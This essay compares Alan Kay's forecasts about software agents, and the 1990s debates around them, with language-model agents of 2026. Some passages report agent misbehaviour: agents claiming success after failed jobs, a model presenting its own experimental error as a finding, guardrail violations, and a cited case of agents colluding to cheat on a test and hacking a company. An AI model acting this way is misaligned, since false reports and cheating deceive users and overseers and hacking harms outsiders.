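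The difficulty remained because people had to write the softbot's library by hand, describing each service in terms the planner could use, and services kept changing. In their 1999 review, *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu considered this one of the main obstacles for the field. For example, two programs that arrange a journey must agree on what "first leg" means, and the phrase means something else outside travel. Web pages added to the problem by mixing information with display instructions, so a program that had learned to read a page had to learn again when the layout changed. Nwana and Ndumu found few researchers working on shared definitions, and thought the softbot was arguably still the state of the art five years after its publication.

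### Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, thought agents were the wrong goal. He and Maes debated this at two conferences in 1997 (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the screen, predict what the computer would do, and take responsibility for the result. He also doubted that a program could work out what a user intended (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*).

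His best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland that plotted their ages against the days it took to decide on their treatment. His team first thought some odd lines on the chart were a bug, but the lines represented groups of young people arrested together in drug raids. He said that the eye picks up such a pattern in a tenth of a second, and that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate it.

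Maes answered that Shneiderman's displays worked for professionals with well-organized data. Her users might spend a couple of hours a week on the Web, which was unstructured, changed all the time and could not be drawn on a chart. People also had more and more to keep track of, and they delegate when they are overloaded. She did not want to replace direct manipulation, since users still had to be able to do things themselves. An agent could work inside one of Shneiderman's displays, highlighting films that the user might like.

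Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods below the surface, like those that adjust a car engine, as long as the driver could still predict what the car would do. He objected more strongly to agents that looked human, and quoted Maes's own prediction that agents would appear as living entities on the screen, with facial expressions. She replied that he was quoting other work from her laboratory, on animated characters. But the sentence is almost word for word from *Intelligent Software*, where Maes was writing about software agents that act for their users. By 1997 she agreed with him that the most successful agents were practically invisible. By Kay's argument, that was also the safer choice, since users would expect less of an agent without a face.

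Shneiderman and Maes agreed less about responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of autonomous agents would lead people to blame the computer for programmers' or operators' mistakes. Maes said that people should answer for their agents, as for any other software running on their behalf. Her answer assigns blame, but doesn't address whether the user could have foreseen the mistake. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that people switch off automation they can't predict. Maes said it would be very hard to make agents that were always right, so she had chosen tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm. Maes was the leading advocate of agents, so her statement is good evidence that Kay's low opinion of their competence still held thirteen years later.

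Shneiderman ended by asking researchers to study real users doing real tasks. Neither speaker presented a study comparing the same people doing the same job with and without an agent. The question was still open two years later, when Shneiderman discussed it again on a conference panel, *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999).

### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that better agents would not help. He argued in *Agents of Alienation* that people make themselves dumber so that the agent looks smart. They defer to the program because it is supposed to be smart, he said, begin to think of it as a person, and gradually limit themselves to what it can represent. He wrote that owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contorted themselves to take down simple notes and favoured tasks that fit its database.

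Maes answered that delegating always means giving up some knowledge, and that this is usually worthwhile. She let a mechanic fix her car without learning about cars herself, because she preferred to learn about other things. Her argument works less well for news than for cars, because an owner can tell whether a car runs, but readers can't easily tell what an agent has left out. Two findings in Middleton's survey support Lanier here. People who relied only on Ringo, a music recommender, missed new music, because nobody rated it until somebody chose it. LIRA, which collected web pages, did as well as a human, but the pages it picked were very similar.

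The DowQuest users are evidence against Lanier. They gave the program too much credit at first, but when it failed they dropped it instead of adapting to it. Lanier also weakened his case against all agents by allowing an exception. He would be satisfied if users could see and edit the program's picture of them, though he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. The MIT meeting agent partly met this condition, since it showed its reasons and let users change its ratings of people and topics. It would still be an agent by the definition Kay took from McCarthy and Selfridge.

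### Kay's near-term claims in 1999

Nwana and Ndumu, who worked at BT's research laboratories and had built agents themselves, saw little progress since 1994. They argued that Maes's original idea, an assistant that learns by watching its user work in any program, had been replaced by an easier one, a stored profile used to recommend things on the Web. They also argued that an agent that has to model its user may not be worth the trouble for a simple task, while a complex task requires the agent to understand both the user and the task deeply. They listed requests that a really useful information agent would handle, including "Keep me updated on the Iraq crisis", and said that virtually no such system existed. They warned that many colleagues would disagree.

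The evidence supports Kay's forecast that agents would not be very competent for some time. The measured results were modest, and Maes agreed with the critics about the products on sale. The softbot and the 1999 review also support Kay's warning about presenting all databases as one system.

The evidence for disappointment is thinner. It consists of the DowQuest observations, the 127 suggestions that users of Open Sesame! ignored, and complaints such as Nwana and Ndumu's own annoyance with Microsoft's animated paper clip. Users of NewT were satisfied, and users of Kasbah were satisfied on the whole. Kasbah was an MIT marketplace where a person could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD and accept no less than $9. Kay's argument would lead one to expect this satisfaction, since users of both programs had been promised little. Kasbah's users still wanted the agents to negotiate more like people.

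A modest go-fer existed by the middle of the decade, if NewT counts as one, and Kay's hope for useful programs with only a little intelligence looks reasonable. There was no librarian that could navigate hundreds of unfamiliar databases. The agents also did not ask for advice in the way he had described. The meeting agent gave no response when it was unsure, and it asked questions only after a mistake.

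Hardly anyone compared agents with tools, so these prototypes could not show whether agents give people more power. Nwana and Ndumu called the near-absence of studies with real users "truly worrying". A trial with several people in the laboratory that built the program also provides little evidence about strangers who use it for years, or about tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Some problems appear only when agents are popular. Lanier predicted that advertisers would learn to bribe or hack agents, but no advertiser had reason to target a mail agent with several users.

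## How language-model agents compare with the forecast

The agents of 2026 are large language models running in a loop with software tools. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier of paper bags. A control program passes the request to the model with a list of tools, such as a web search and a spreadsheet. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a search for wholesalers. The control program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model reads everything so far and writes its next request. It might open three price lists, enter the prices in the spreadsheet, and stop when it can name the cheapest supplier.

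Researchers have studied these agents in controlled tests, where the right outcome is known, and in real use. Records of real use cover far more people and jobs but rarely show whether the work was good.

### The librarian and the single system

Kay's librarian agent was meant to find things in databases that its user did not know. *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled test of a similar task, using 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. People who tried them gave up on about 70 percent after two hours. OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about half. By that standard, such an agent existed in 2025, at least for questions with one short answer. The accountants in Apple's study wanted to keep up with their clients, not to answer questions of that kind.

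Agents can also work ordinary desktop programs through the screen, as a person does. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a controlled test of this skill, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

The single large system, which Kay called remarkably hard, has come about in a way he did not describe. In the 1990s, the softbot's builders had to write a formal description of every Internet service it used. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and other large AI companies later adopted, moves that work to the services' owners. An owner sets up a server that sends any agent a list of what the service can do, described in ordinary language, and the form each request must take. The model uses the list to choose which service to use.

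The protocol does not standardize what words mean across services. One program may count everyone who asked for a price as a customer, and another only those who paid. The agent has to notice the difference each time, as a human librarian would. Nobody has found one structure that fits all databases, but they may still look like one system to the user.

Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* is a controlled test of how well this works across simulated business applications. The score is the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking guardrails, or rules about what it must not do. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, completed 94 percent of the objectives but scored 79.3 percent, so it lost more marks by breaking guardrails than by leaving work unfinished. Simulated applications are probably tidier than a real company's, but "remarkably hard" describes the problem much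 less well now than when Nwana and Ndumu reviewed the field in 1999.

### Overnight briefings and errands

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes very close to Kay's go-fer. It does research overnight based on the user's past conversations, and also on their mail and calendar if they connect them. In the morning it presents the results as a set of cards. Producing Kay's breakfast newspaper of 1990, which had a cancelled meeting among its headlines, would take little more than this.

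Newer products also run errands. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026), OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, after launching them in September for more expensive plans. Dots can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

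These facts about real use are fairly limited. Setting up an account takes a few minutes, and the figure does not show how many people still used Muse a month later or whether they liked what it brought them. It does show that Kay was right to think people would welcome such a program, or at least try it. Dots go beyond the 1984 go-fer by running errands. Lanier's prediction that advertisers would try to bribe or hack agents matters more now that agents have millions of users and can spend those users' money.

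### Asking for advice when stuck

Kay expected an agent to ask for advice when stuck, which the MIT meeting agent did not do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the best evidence from real use on what agents do now. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and actions by agents that other companies built on its models.

In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had a model sort the reasons:

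| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of this is close to what McCarthy and Selfridge had in mind. But Anthropic could not tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and noted that some of its questions may have been unnecessary. To find out, someone would have to count the times it carried on when it should have asked.

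Agents look worse in controlled tests. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports how often models from earlier in 2026 claimed success after failing at jobs that involved several applications. Claude Opus did so in 72 percent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent, and Gemini in 91 percent. An agent that reports a failed job as done will not ask for help with it, and its user has no reason to offer any.

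Artificial Analysis also measures how often models answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong and declined answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16 has a rate of 24/40, or 60 percent. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

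The wide range, from 4 to 59 percent, suggests that how often a model guesses depends a good deal on how its company trains it. But these rates are only indirect evidence about whether an agent would ask the user to explain an unclear request, because the test is about facts, which an agent could look up instead of asking.

### Competence and disappointment

The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Someone could cite these scores to argue that Kay's warning about competence no longer applies.

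The research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, got a different result when it tried to hand its own work to AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the October round of this controlled test. Six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the planning of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

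In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did not conclude that two-thirds of the work was automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and a human employee would have to revise work with so many faults. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

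*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

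The mathematics problems have definite answers that a model can work towards. At Epoch, the models also did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judging what mattered. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer produced a simple one.

Kay expected an agent to ask questions when it was stuck, but Epoch's rules did not allow any. A short question about the text limit might have saved the experiment. The test is good evidence that agents cannot yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence of how well they do under a person who answers questions and checks drafts. For well-defined work, Kay's "for some time" seems to have ended after roughly forty years.

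His prediction of disappointment is harder to check. Users of DowQuest gave up after one bad list, but Claude Code's users seem to trust it more over time. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers, apparently because they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. But disappointed users would have left before their 750th session, so these figures don't measure how common disappointment is.

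Users may also fail to notice when an agent performs poorly, a problem Kay did not mention. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. With AI the work took 19 percent longer, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The user illusion persisted even though the program did not live up to it. Zapier's false reports of success could have the same effect, since a user who reads that the job is done may not check.

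### Whether agents beat tools

The trial by Becker and colleagues is also the kind of comparison that Shneiderman and Maes lacked in 1997. Taken alone, it counts against Kay's forecast that agents would give more leverage than tools. But the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. When the same research group, METR, tried to run a later version, some programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. This spoiled the comparison, though it suggests that those programmers found AI useful for such tasks.

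Records of real use support Kay's forecast. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, more than doubled after late 2025. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Programmers already had excellent tools, and they are unlikely to spend half the working week using an agent that is less useful than those tools.

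Chart-making at Epoch is a smaller but clearer example. Hong and colleagues dropped basic charts from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates making them. For decades people made such charts themselves with charting software, but now it is easier to describe the chart. Kay's forecast has probably come true for programming and jobs like this, but nobody has yet shown that it has for work that depends on judgment.

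Kay valued agents because they extended their user's will, which requires them to keep to what the user wants. The forbidden actions in AutomationBench-AA are mild failures to do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents worked together for days to cheat on a test and hacked another company. Kay's 1984 passage warns only about agents that understand too little.

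### Where mistakes can be undone

Kay added in 1990 that agents would spread first in work where errors are easy to reverse. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few percent. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can undo a bad change. Only 0.8 percent of the sampled actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

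This is real use, and it fits the forecast well. The order of the products fits too, since agents were editing code well before OpenAI let them shop for ordinary subscribers. But there are other possible explanations. Programmers built the agents and naturally tried them on their own work, and code is easy to test, which helps both in training a model and in checking what it does. The sample also exaggerates programming's lead, because one programming job can involve hundreds of small actions, each counted separately. A model classified which actions were irreversible, without data on what happened afterwards.

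A better test would compare fields where work is equally easy to check but harder to undo in some than in others. Until someone makes that comparison, Kay's forecast counts as correct, but his reason for it may be wrong.

### Learning competence

The third development Kay considered unlikely was that the AI techniques of 1984 would hold the seeds of an architecture that can learn competence. Language models do learn their competence, without the kind of rules that specialists supplied to expert systems. A model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Training starts with random weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After very many repetitions, the model can write and answer questions. Developers then have it attempt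 tasks and reinforce whatever led to success.

Neural networks already existed in 1984. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had built one that learned. The paper that made the modern way of adjusting weights famous appeared in 1986, so people were working on the method at about the time Kay wrote. Selfridge, one of the two men Kay credited with the idea of the agent, had also worked on an early relative of the technique that eventually made agents good. His "Pandemonium" of 1958 improved itself by changing how much weight each demon's shout received.

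Kay was right if "AI techniques" means the techniques in fashion in 1984. Expert systems did not develop into anything that learns competence, and neither did Lenat's EURISKO or CYC. Today's agents descend from work that most of the AI industry ignored at the time, so Kay was too pessimistic if the phrase covers everything researchers had tried by then. The narrower reading seems better, because the remark comes in the same discussion as the joke about designer jeans.

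On both readings, Kay was right about "the near future", since neural networks took about three decades to show what they could do. As he expected, modestly intelligent and useful programs, such as NewT and the spam filter, came long before anything someone might call an adult human mentality. Latent Space reported that "Greg", evidently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, thinks artificial general intelligence has now arrived. Even if he is right, it arrived long after those programs.

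Today's agents may still not learn competence in the sense Kay meant. Maes's agents improved by watching their user, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reported a controlled test in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch saw little evidence that they improved with experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later, shows that a model can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it, but that is a different skill from improving from one game to the next.

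Language models improved at another game, Slay the Spire, because developers trained new models, whereas people get better at it by playing. Mantell and Stewart reported that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic level. At the hardest level, the best model won 20 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players.
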